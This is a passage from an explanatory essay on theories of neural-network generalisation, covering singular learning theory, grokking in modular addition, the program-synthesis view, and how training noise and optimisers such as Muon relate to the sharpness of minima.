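The formula also shows why counting weights is misleading. In a model with a million weights and no flat directions, $\lambda$ would be 500,000, and the second term would be about 4.6 million at $n=10{,}000$. Guessing among ten classes gives a total of only $10{,}000\times\ln10\approx23{,}000$. A network could beat that only if its $\lambda$ were below about 2,500, the value for a model with 5,000 weights and no flat directions.

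*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that if the model can represent the true distribution, the same coefficient gives the expected generalisation error of Bayesian prediction, which is about $\lambda/n$. This error is for predictions averaged over the whole posterior, not for one trained network.

*Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) states explicitly that low free energy and good generalisation are different goals. Complexity adds $\lambda\ln n$ to the free energy but only $\lambda$ to the total generalisation loss. Adding $\lambda/n$ to the losses in the example gives expected losses at $n = 10{,}000$ of 0.015 for the accurate solution and 0.016 for the simpler one, yet the posterior still strongly favours the simpler one.

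### Measuring effective complexity

Hoogland's central claim is that more degenerate solutions use fewer effective parameters, compute simpler functions and generalise better. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on the theory, described learning to Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, as a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of complexity. Furman and Murfet are both among Lau and colleagues, who present $\lambda$ as a measure of a network's effective complexity and propose a way to estimate it:

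1. Start from the trained weights $\theta^*$ and run a noisy version of SGD, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), with a pull back towards $\theta^*$.
2. Record the average training loss along the way and subtract the loss at $\theta^*$.
3. Multiply the difference by $n/\ln n$.

This resembles the expected sharpness in the PAC-Bayes bound, but that noise had the same size in every direction, so steep directions contributed most. Here the weights stay closer to $\theta^*$ in steep directions, so each direction in which the loss is quadratic raises the average loss by about $(\ln n)/(2n)$, however steep it is. Multiplying by $n/\ln n$ makes each contribution 1/2.

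When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate of $\lambda$ and raised test accuracy. The estimates differed even when the training losses were all close to zero. These results fit the claim about effective complexity, but the standard account predicts that higher learning rates and smaller batches also reduce sharpness, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

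It is also hard to know how accurate the estimates are, because the exact value of $\lambda$ is unknown for most networks. Mathematicians have calculated it for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together without a nonlinearity. Lau and colleagues' estimates were accurate for such networks with up to 100 million weights, and in a later benchmark, *From Global to Local* (2025), samplers that adapt their step sizes did even better. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that SGLD is not guaranteed to converge and that tuning it can take substantial resources. Murfet told Filan that the absolute values for language models are probably wrong, but he had more confidence in how the values change during training.

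*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) compares estimates of $\lambda$ with theoretical values in two settings. For trained linear networks that pass 100 numbers through a layer of width $r$, theory predicts $\lambda=100r-0.5r^2$. The best fit to the estimates was close, with leading terms $87.3r-0.43r^2$. For polynomials of degree up to about 1,000, the estimates were well below the predicted value of about half the degree.

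The estimator probably counts some directions as flat because high powers of small inputs are almost zero. At $x=0.5$, for instance, $x^{100}$ is about $10^{-30}$, so its coefficient hardly affects the loss. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs to a short interval lets different polynomials compute the same function, but two different polynomials never agree exactly on a whole interval.

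### What happens to λ during grokking

Grokking offers a useful test. If $\lambda$ measures effective complexity, it should be lower once a network has moved from memorising to generalising.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a network to add numbers modulo 53, using one hidden layer of 1,024 units that each squared their input. They repeated the experiment from 100 random starts and estimated $\lambda$ from the training data alone. After the network had fitted its training pairs, $\lambda$ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on held-out pairs climbed sharply.

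Cullen and colleagues also tracked the Hessian trace. It closely followed $\lambda$ until the end of the grokking phase, so in this experiment both measures reflected the jump in much the same way. They diverged only after both accuracies had levelled off, when $\lambda$ kept falling to a plateau and the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay, which shrinks the weights, was simplifying the solution while sharpening its remaining directions. This late stage favours $\lambda$ as a measure, since the trace rose without any loss of accuracy.

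They also derived formulas for $\lambda$ before and after grokking, but these alone do not explain the fall. For addition modulo $p$ with $K$ hidden units, the memorising solution has $\lambda$ of at most $\tfrac12pK$, and a typical generalising solution has $\tfrac12K(3p-1)$. In the experiment, these values are 27,136 and 80,896, so the generalising solution would be about three times as complex. Its $\lambda$ would fall below the memorising maximum only if it effectively used fewer than 344 of the 1,024 units, which the theory allows. The comparison is also uneven, because the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only directions in the second.

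Values of $\lambda$ are also hard to compare between architectures. Cullen and colleagues found that the final value grew in proportion to the hidden layer's width, even though networks of every width generalised. Lakkapragada fitted a wide ReLU network and a simple model built from sine waves to a sine-wave problem. The ReLU network memorised and the simple model generalised, but the ReLU network had the lower $\lambda$ because it had so many redundant weights.

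Lakkapragada's main experiment tested whether the delay between memorising and generalising in grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. The trend went in the expected direction but explained little of the variation between runs. In a second test, on 60 very small networks that learn in several stages, the direction of the trend depended on how Lakkapragada identified the stages. Free energy may therefore help to describe which solution a network reaches, but so far it is a poor predictor of when the network reaches it.

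### From Bayesian learning to SGD

Watanabe's theorems describe a posterior over all weight settings, while SGD follows a single path through those settings. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to SGD as only a conjecture. Hoogland lists this difference between Bayesian learning and SGD as the biggest reason to doubt that the theory applies to deep learning. Pakman and colleagues' comparison of trained and randomly sampled networks suggests that the difference matters most when data are scarce.

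One reply is that noisy training may approach something like the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late-stage SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They find that, with suitable training settings, the distribution of the weights settles locally into a version of the posterior adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each region.

In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) gives a more direct argument, using gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction. Take the loss $u^4v^2$, which is zero along both axes. Away from the origin, $\lambda$ is 1/2 on the line $v=0$ and 1/4 on the line $u=0$. Suppose the weights start at $(1,0)$. Near the line $v=0$, the loss is below $\epsilon$ when $|v| < \sqrt\epsilon/u^2$, so the valley is 100 times as wide at $u=0.1$ as at $u=1$. Random movement tends to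 carry the weights into the wider part. In the limit of small learning rates, they should reach the line $u=0$ and stay on it.

Larsson generalises this picture to any analytic loss, meaning one that a power series describes near every point. The weights should move towards more and more degenerate parts of the zero-loss set, and the pull should grow without limit as they get closer. This extends the earlier result, that equal noise in all directions penalises the logarithms of the curvatures, to places where curvatures are zero.

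Larsson identifies the likely limit of the process but does not prove that training converges to it, and the analysis excludes ReLU networks. More seriously, ordinary batch noise is uneven and disappears at a perfect fit, so it may not produce the same movement.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, also complicates this view. A reader of Hoogland's post found zero Hessian eigenvalues in a small trained network, but they disappeared after the reader added weight decay. Larsson's result holds with weight decay only if the penalty becomes weak compared with the loss. With a stronger penalty, degeneracy can be at most approximate.

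### How much data the theory needs

The free-energy formula becomes exact as the number of examples grows while the network stays the same size. Large networks are usually far from that limit. At 10,000 examples, $\ln n$ is only 9.2 and $\ln\ln n$ is 2.2, so the terms the short formula leaves out can matter. Murfet told Filan that a constant term from the prior was significant in one small model Murfet's group had studied.

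Cullen and colleagues' experiment shows how large the problem can be. Addition modulo 53 has only 2,809 possible examples. With $\lambda=80{,}896$, the second term of the formula would be about 642,000. A network that ignored its inputs would have a total loss of only about 1,400, so the formula, taken literally, would favour that network.

Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the theory also relies on exact degeneracies, which small imperfections destroy. For example, the loss $w^4+0.0001w^2$ has an exact $\lambda$ of 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. But with 10,000 examples, the relevant weights extend to about 0.1, where the quadratic term is only 1% of the quartic one, so the loss behaves as if $\lambda$ were 1/4. The exact value would matter only with well over 100 million examples.

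The number of examples needed to guarantee the formula can grow exponentially with the number of weights. Vaintrob also cites an analysis of modular addition in which each hidden unit acts like a random draw from a common distribution. The leading term of the free energy then depends on an integral over that distribution rather than on the neighbourhood of any single solution.

Vaintrob still considers the measured coefficient useful as a description of how the loss responds to noise at a given scale, and compares it to heat capacity in physics. In the example above, an estimate near 1/4 would describe learning from 10,000 examples better than the exact value does. The argument weakens the case for explaining grokking with Watanabe's theorems, but it doesn't invalidate the measurements.

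### Why the favoured solutions should be the right ones

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory shows that learning favours some solutions, but not why those solutions suit real problems. That question would remain even with perfect Bayesian learning and plenty of data, because the answer depends on the parameter-function map, which the general theorems don't specify.

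Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that computes polynomials, in which the coefficients of higher powers are products of more weights. Skalse claims that $\lambda$ is lower for $x^4$ than for simpler functions. Murfet was right to question this in a reply. Ten of the 15 directions are free for both $x^4$ and the zero function, so $\lambda$ is 5/2 for both.

A smaller example does support the argument. Suppose a model has one weight $b$ and computes $f(x)=b^3x^2$, and its only training example has input 0 and correct answer 0, so every value of $b$ fits. The coefficient $b^3$ is within 0.001 of 0 over a range of $b$ with width 0.2, but within 0.001 of 1 over a range of only about 0.00067. The range that gives nearly the zero function is therefore about 300 times as wide as the range that gives nearly $x^2$. Writing the model as $f(x)=(1-b^3)x^2$ reverses this ratio, although the model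 can still compute exactly the same functions.

Murfet replied that $\lambda$ measures complexity relative to a particular model, not the length of the shortest program for a function. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than examples can generalise at all, but accepted that the existing results are "far from resolving" why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. The theory does make this second question more specific, because it becomes partly a question of why natural data lead neural networks to solutions with low $\lambda$.

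Skalse instead attributes generalisation to the network's parameter-function map, which gives simple functions far more weight settings, a bias that $P(f)$ measures. Skalse argues that, given this assumption, singular learning theory is not needed to explain generalisation. Skalse still expects low $\lambda$ to correlate with simplicity in real networks, and agrees with Murfet that the theory may help to explain sudden changes during training. Murfet thinks the theory is currently useful for studying those changes and the internal structure that emerges with them. That work is more about what the landscape can show about a network's mechanism than about why the network generalises.

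## The view that networks generalise by learning algorithms

Zach Furman, one of Lau's co-authors, explains generalisation by what a network computes internally rather than by the shape of its loss landscape. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman argues that networks generalise because training finds simple mechanisms built from small, reusable steps. A network that has learned the method behind its training examples can apply it to new ones.

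### What counts as a program

Furman's definition of a program limits each piece to a few inputs. A piece with 20 yes-or-no inputs could store a separate answer for each of about a million combinations. A piece with two can distinguish only four combinations, so anything complicated has to come from how the pieces are combined.

The definition also excludes the architecture's structure. Otherwise even a network that had memorised random labels would count as containing a program, and the hypothesis could not explain why only some networks generalise.

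Furman compares deep learning to Solomonoff induction, an idealised learning method that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, and even approximations take exponential time. Furman hypothesises that gradient-based training achieves something similar with a practical amount of computation. This would explain the random-label experiment, because a fairly simple program can produce the true labels, but nothing much simpler than a lookup table can produce random ones. However, any theory with a bias towards simplicity, including the one based on $P(f)$, explains the experiment in the same way, so supporting Furman's hypothesis requires evidence from inside trained networks.

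### Adding numbers on a circle

The most detailed evidence comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which explains how a small network adds numbers modulo 113. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, with one attention layer followed by 512 ReLU units. It received each number as one of 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

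The trained network places the numbers around a circle. At frequency $k$, the number $n$ sits $kn/113$ of a turn from the start, so its coordinates are

$$\bigl(\cos(w_kn),\ \sin(w_kn)\bigr),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The wrap from 112 back to 0 needs no special treatment, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns. The network uses five such circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

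Take the sum $100+20$, for which the correct answer is 7. At frequency 14, the calculation has three steps:

1. **Embedding.** The number 100 lands 12 full turns and 44/113 of another from the start, at 140.2°, with coordinates $(-0.77,\,0.64)$. The number 20 lands at 172.0°, with coordinates $(-0.99,\,0.14)$.
2. **Adding the angles.** The attention layer and the ReLU units multiply these coordinates together and combine them according to two trigonometric identities:

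$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)\approx0.76-0.09=0.67,$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)\approx-0.63-0.11=-0.74.$$

3. **Reading out the answer.** The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)=\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The number 7 sits at $(0.67,\,-0.74)$, exactly where the two angles add up to, so its score is 1. But one circle is not enough to pick it out reliably. Eight steps at frequency 14 come to 112/113 of a turn, so 15 sits almost on top of 7 and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from all five circles:

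| Frequency | Score for 7 | Score for 15 | Score for 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

If the five circles count equally, no wrong answer scores more than 2.59.

### Testing whether the network uses the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found waves at these frequencies throughout the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs, and 433 of the 512 ReLU units closely followed a formula with a single frequency. To test whether the network depended on these patterns, they replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss again. The "ten directions" in the table are the combinations of ReLU units that carry the sine and cosine for each of the five frequencies.

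| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000241 |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 0.000000248 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the outputs | 0.000000072 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.000000119 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than guessing without the ten directions. It does better than the intact network when only those directions are kept. This is strong evidence that the network gets its answers from the algorithm and that most of what remains is interference. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, used different frequencies, but the removals had the same effects.

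The cosines explained less of the variation in the outputs for some other versions of the network. They explained only 64% when the training set contained 80% of the pairs, and 71–74% in networks trained with dropout, which switched off a random fifth of the ReLU units at each step. These networks still answered at least 99% of new pairs correctly, so they were computing something that the formula leaves out.

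### The algorithm forms before test accuracy rises

The network showed grokking, meaning that it fitted its training pairs early and generalised much later. Nanda and colleagues tracked two losses during training to find out when the algorithm formed. The restricted loss is computed with only the five frequencies kept in the outputs, so it measures how well the algorithm performs alone. The excluded loss is computed with those frequencies removed, so it measures how well the rest of the network still fits the training pairs.

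Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, although the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the algorithm. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

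Most of the algorithm was in place before performance on new pairs jumped, so Furman's claim that the two "move together" is slightly too simple. Elsewhere in the essay, Furman acknowledges that the jump came a little later, when the memorised solution was removed.

The jump also depended on weight decay or another suitable form of regularisation. Without any, the network never generalised. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising requires a more complex solution as the training set grows, while the algorithm's complexity stays the same. Consistent with this, networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised without delay.

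This task is a favourable case for the hypothesis because its inputs are unrelated symbols, so the network cannot smooth between neighbouring numbers until it has learned which numbers are neighbours. Photographs are different, since similar images already have similar pixel values.

### What later work has added

Nanda and colleagues described the finished algorithm but not how training arrives at it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied that process in simpler networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which compete until one dominates. The dominant frequency tends to be the one that starts out largest and whose waves are best aligned between the two layers.

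He and colleagues also showed that each unit alone gives a noisy answer, but combining many units with different alignments cancels most of the errors. For units that square their input, they proved that the only remaining false signals are at $2a$ and $2b$, each half as strong as the signal for the correct answer. For $100+20$ modulo 113, the false signals are at 87 and 40.

According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), earlier research had not fully explained why training produces waves. Waves can represent modular addition, but this does not guarantee that gradient descent will find them. The paper tries to derive them from statistics of the training data, without first assuming that waves are relevant.

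Researchers have also disagreed about whether all these networks learn the same algorithm. Some networks appear to average the two positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract procedure, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and together they leave only one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing the shapes of the internal representations across hundreds of circuits. Whether two networks have learned the same algorithm can therefore depend on how abstractly we describe them.

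Networks can also contain much of the algorithm without generalising. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks to add modulo 97 with 30% of the training labels wrong. The networks answered 0.40% of new pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Swaroop then measured each hidden unit's main frequency and the positions of its waves, and used these to replace the unit's weights with clean waves. The rebuilt networks scored 95.8%. Since Swaroop supplied the clean wave shapes, the original networks did not contain a complete working algorithm. But the result shows that finding algorithmic structure in a network is not enough to conclude that the network generalises.

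Some evidence suggests that larger networks use a similar method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights add numbers up to 99. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. In one model, GPT-J, they replaced the internal representation of one number with the helix's prediction for another. This raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 using the model's real representation of the second number and 3.09 using a polynomial with as many terms as the helix.

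This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition. It is less clear that the models follow a single algorithm from start to finish. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a rival study of the same three models, which concluded that the models rely on a collection of heuristics in specific neurons.

### Flatness as a sign of a simple mechanism

Furman argues that flatness may be a sign of a simple mechanism, but is not the reason a network generalises. A simple mechanism leaves part of the network unused, such as ReLU units that never activate, and this creates flat directions. Furman prefers to measure this kind of robustness to changes in the weights with the local learning coefficient.

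In a reply to a reader, Furman suggests how such degeneracy could also influence training. If moving the weights in some direction does not alter the function, it does not alter the loss either, so the slope in that direction is zero and SGD has difficulty leaving. An inactive ReLU unit, for instance, receives no gradient and tends to stay inactive. This could explain why training stays at a simple solution, but not why it gets there. In the two-weight network, the slope along the curve $uv=1$ is zero at both sharp and flat minima, so it does not favour either.

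Furman disagrees with the standard account of where the bias towards simple solutions comes from, tentatively attributing it to the structure of the average loss rather than to SGD noise. Furman calls this view somewhat controversial and does not set out the full argument for it, but argues that networks learn well under many different optimisers and settings, so the explanation probably lies in something these cases share. They all have a loss with two parts: the parameter-function map and a measure of how far the outputs are from the correct answers. The second part is simple, and much less successful kinds of model also use it, so Furman expects the parameter-function map to matter most.

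The modular-addition experiment supports part of this view. Nanda and colleagues trained on the whole training set at every step, so the network learned its algorithm without batch noise. But it also needed regularisation, which is separate from both batch noise and the loss on the examples. Furman accepts that weight decay drove the change in this case and says it is unclear how far that explanation extends. The clearest example of a learned algorithm therefore does not show that the loss alone favours simple programs.

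### Simple programs or simple functions?

A commenter called Artemy questioned whether the hypothesis needs programs at all. A network's weights and architecture already form a program, and this program is the same length for all networks with the same architecture. Generalisation also depends only on which function the network computes, not on how the network computes it. Artemy therefore suggested that training finds simple functions, meaning those that some short program could compute.

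Furman replied that there is a level between the weights and the function, which the essay calls the effective program. Inactive units and other redundancies can make this program much simpler than the number of weights suggests. This level matters because training starts from the current implementation and changes it in small steps. A short program for the same function may exist, but that doesn't help gradient descent if the current weights compute the function another way. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore change differently as training continues.

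The two-weight network is an example, since gradient descent can be stable at $(1,1)$ but unstable at $(10,0.1)$. But both settings multiply the input by two numbers in turn, so they arguably have the same mechanism. The example shows that the weights matter as well as the function, but not that programs are the right way to describe the difference.

Artemy accepted the distinction but maintained that the central claim is about the learned function. Furman largely agreed, adding that a bias towards simplicity helps only if real tasks have simple solutions, which is a fact about the world, not networks. This weakens the case that generalisation requires structured computation. The effective program may explain why training reaches a particular function, but any other mechanism that computes the same function would generalise equally well.

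Artemy also asked whether the bias could simply be $P(f)$, the probability of getting a function from random weights. Furman thought there was a good chance that something like this was about 80% of the explanation, but that it could not be the whole explanation, because gradient descent cannot reach every function that random weights can produce.

### What the hypothesis leaves open

Furman concedes that examples as clear as modular addition are rare. The essay's other main example is InceptionV1, an image network in which researchers traced a car detector back to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Current methods usually explain only a small part of a language model. Furman replies that the structure may exist in a form researchers cannot yet read. The essay compares this to a study that applied neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running Atari games and failed to reveal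 how the chip worked, although it was certainly running programs. The analogy shows that failing to find a program is weak evidence against one, but it is not evidence that the program exists.

There is also no agreed definition of a program in a network with continuous weights. Suppose a network uses an extra step, and we gradually shrink the weights leading out of it to zero. By the end the network no longer uses the step, but there is no natural point at which one program becomes the other. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied was similarly ambiguous between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, when it contained both memorised answers and a growing algorithm. Without a definition, it is hard to say which results would count against the hypothesis. Furman hopes that degeneracy will help to define a program, since inactive units let a continuous change of weights add or remove a discrete part.

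How gradient descent finds these algorithms is also unexplained. There are about $10^{30}$ possible programs of 100 bits, and gradient descent follows the local slope rather than trying them one by one. Furman speculates that simple programs may lie along the paths to more complex ones, so that training can build up a solution in stages, but there is no theory yet of when such paths exist.

Sometimes training cannot find a simple program even though one exists. Furman gives the example of pseudorandom functions, which short programs can compute but whose outputs look random to any efficient test. If SGD could learn these functions in a reasonable time, it would break the cryptography that relies on them. An exhaustive search for short programs would eventually find the functions, so simplicity alone cannot determine what a network learns.

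## Does training noise seek flatness, and is noise needed?

The proofs that label noise steers training towards flat minima cover only networks with a single output. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that with several outputs, the same kind of noise can steer training towards sharp minima. It is also unclear how much the noise matters, since networks can generalise well without it.

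### When noise favours sharp minima

Xu and colleagues study a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. The training targets come from a fixed linear rule plus random noise, which can be stronger in some outputs than others. Infinitely many weight settings reproduce the rule exactly. Their sharpness, measured by the Hessian trace, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

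To find out which of these settings SGD selects, Xu and colleagues start from an earlier result. With small steps, SGD behaves on average as if it were minimising

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_B\lVert\nabla L_B(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on a batch $B$. The added term penalises large batch gradients. At a minimum the batch gradients average to zero, so the term measures how much they fluctuate. As the learning rate shrinks, SGD selects the minima where they fluctuate least. Full-batch gradient descent has no such preference, because its gradient is zero at every minimum.

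Fluctuation is not the same as sharpness. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, each batch holds one example, and the label for output $f_j$ has independent noise with variance $\sigma_j^2$. At a minimum, the trace and the fluctuation $S$ are

$$\mathrm{tr}\,H=\sum_j\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f_j\rVert^2,\qquad S=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f_j\rVert^2.$$

Both add up how sensitive each output is to the weights, but $S$ counts the noisier outputs more heavily. If all outputs are equally noisy, $S$ is a fixed multiple of the trace and SGD selects the flattest minimum. Xu and colleagues prove that, in their model, SGD does this only when the outputs are equally noisy.

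For example, suppose a two-layer network should copy two independent inputs, each with variance 1, to two outputs. The noise has standard deviation 1 in the first output and 10 in the second. Both solutions in the table copy the inputs perfectly.

| Solution | Sensitivity of quiet output | Sensitivity of noisy output | Trace | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattest | 4 | 4 | 8 | 404 |
| Selected by SGD | 15.8 | 3.0 | 18.7 | 313 |

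In the flattest solution, each input passes through two weights of 1. In the solution that SGD selects, the path to the quiet output has weights of 0.38 and 2.67, and the path to the noisy output has weights of 1.19 and 0.84. The weight of 0.38 weakens the signal in one hidden unit. A weight of zero connects that unit to the noisy output, and the weaker signal makes the gradient for this weight fluctuate less. The weight of 2.67 restores the signal for the quiet output but raises the trace. If the noise in the noisy output had a standard deviation of 100, the trace would be about 146.

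In this model, the final sharpness does not depend on the starting weights, though multiplying all the labels by a constant changes it. Whether training raises or lowers sharpness therefore depends on how sharp the network was at the start. A fall in sharpness during training is weak evidence that noise favours flatness, since it may only show that the network started somewhere sharper.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers. With both squared error and cross-entropy, training led to sharper solutions when the label noise was more uneven. In a linear network, they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, and the sharpness stopped rising. The effect therefore differs from the progressive sharpening that Cohen and colleagues observed, which occurs without noise.

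How often the reversal matters depends on how uneven the noise is in real data. Huang and Deng treat it as an exception to SGD's usual preference for flat regions, whereas Xu and colleagues regard flatness as the special case. They suggest that language data are very uneven, because a word like "the" is much easier to predict than most nouns and verbs, and that this unevenness could explain why transformers sharpen during training.

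The theory assumes small learning rates, and Xu and colleagues accept that large ones might suppress the sharpening. The theory also requires noise that the network cannot fit, because batch noise disappears once the network fits the training data perfectly.

### Training without batch noise

If SGD's bias comes from a penalty on batch gradients, it should be possible to add the penalty directly and remove the noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, did this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, computing every update from all 50,000 training images. They improved the method in stages:

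| Training method | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Limit on the size of the gradient added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

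Longer training, the new schedule and the limit on the gradient recovered 18.4 of the 20.3 percentage points, which means most of the original gap did not come from a preference among minima. By then the training loss was similar to SGD's, so the remaining gap of about 1.9 points was a difference in generalisation.

The gradient penalty in the formula above closed this gap. It is computed on fixed blocks of training images, so it reproduces the average effect of small batches without randomness. When Geiping and colleagues added it to ordinary SGD, accuracy hardly changed (95.81%), as we would expect if SGD already had this bias.

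These runs still cropped and flipped the training images at random. To remove that randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image before training and kept them fixed. Full-batch training reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same copies. Full-batch training matched or beat SGD on three other image networks, but was about half a point behind on VGG-16.

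Randomness on its own did not help much. Adding one simple kind of random noise to the original full-batch method lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, and another raised it only to 79.25%. SGD still reached 95.25% when it used the same batches in the same order every epoch. Small batches seem to help because of the updates they produce, not because their order is unpredictable.

Defenders of the standard account can fairly reply that full-batch training matched SGD only after Geiping and colleagues added a penalty as a substitute for the noise. The penalty removed about 30% of the errors that remained after the other changes. The experiment shows that random batches are unnecessary, but suggests that the bias they produce is useful. Plots of the loss around the solutions looked flatter after the changes, although such plots depend on the scale of the weights.

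Another reply is that large steps favour flatness without noise, because gradient descent cannot settle where the largest eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$. This reply keeps flatness important but makes noise less so. Larger steps alone were also not enough in this experiment. Without the penalty, doubling the learning rate changed accuracy from 93.85% to 93.75%. With the penalty on blocks of 128, doubling the learning rate raised accuracy from 94.70% to 95.54%.

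### Muon and the stability limit

The argument from large steps also depends on the optimiser. Muon, a recent alternative to SGD and Adam, treats each weight matrix as a whole, adjusting its accumulated gradient so that the update is about equally strong along all its principal directions. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual stability limit applies to Muon.

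Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient before each step, so the limit applies to the curvature rescaled in the same way. Čović and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on a small subset of CIFAR-10, using the full batch at every step. With Adam, the rescaled sharpness hovered around the limit. With Muon, it rose above the limit, but training did not diverge.

Čović and colleagues suggest that Muon's updates may point away from the directions in which the rescaled loss curves most, but they did not test this. If they are right, the largest eigenvalue may not reliably indicate whether training with Muon is stable. The limit would then give no general reason to expect large steps to lead Muon to flat minima. Even so, once training had converged, the unrescaled sharpness fell rapidly under Muon but levelled off under Adam. These runs used the full batch, so batch noise cannot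 have caused the fall.

In a separate experiment, Čović and colleagues compared sharpness with generalisation. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, tuned the settings for each optimiser, and repeated the training 64 times. They measured adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in loss within a neighbourhood scaled to the size of the weights. The table gives the averages, and its Muon results are for a version that also normalises the weights. The accuracy gap is training accuracy minus held-out accuracy.

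| Learning rate | Optimiser | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy gap | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Muon | 90% | 7 points | 0.82 |
| Fixed | SGD | 80% | 7 points | 2.06 |
| Fixed | Adam | 87% | 4 points | 1.93 |
| Decaying | Muon | 94% | 6 points | 0.71 |
| Decaying | SGD | 92% | 6 points | 0.32 |
| Decaying | Adam | 92% | 7 points | 0.56 |

By this measure, Muon found the flattest solutions with a fixed learning rate and the sharpest with a decaying one, where it still had the highest accuracy.

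Among runs with the same optimiser and a fixed learning rate, sharper solutions tended to have larger accuracy gaps. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.69, so sharpness accounted for about 20% to 48% of the variation in the gap. Čović and colleagues conclude that the link between flatness and generalisation holds for Muon about as well as for SGD and Adam.

However, the correlation did not appear with a decaying learning rate, which produced the most accurate networks. Sharpness was also a poor guide to the accuracy gap across optimisers. With a fixed learning rate, networks trained with SGD were about two and a half times as sharp as those trained with Muon but had the same accuracy gap. Adaptive sharpness may therefore still depend on something other than the function the network computes, as Čović and colleagues acknowledge.

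### Guessing the weights at random

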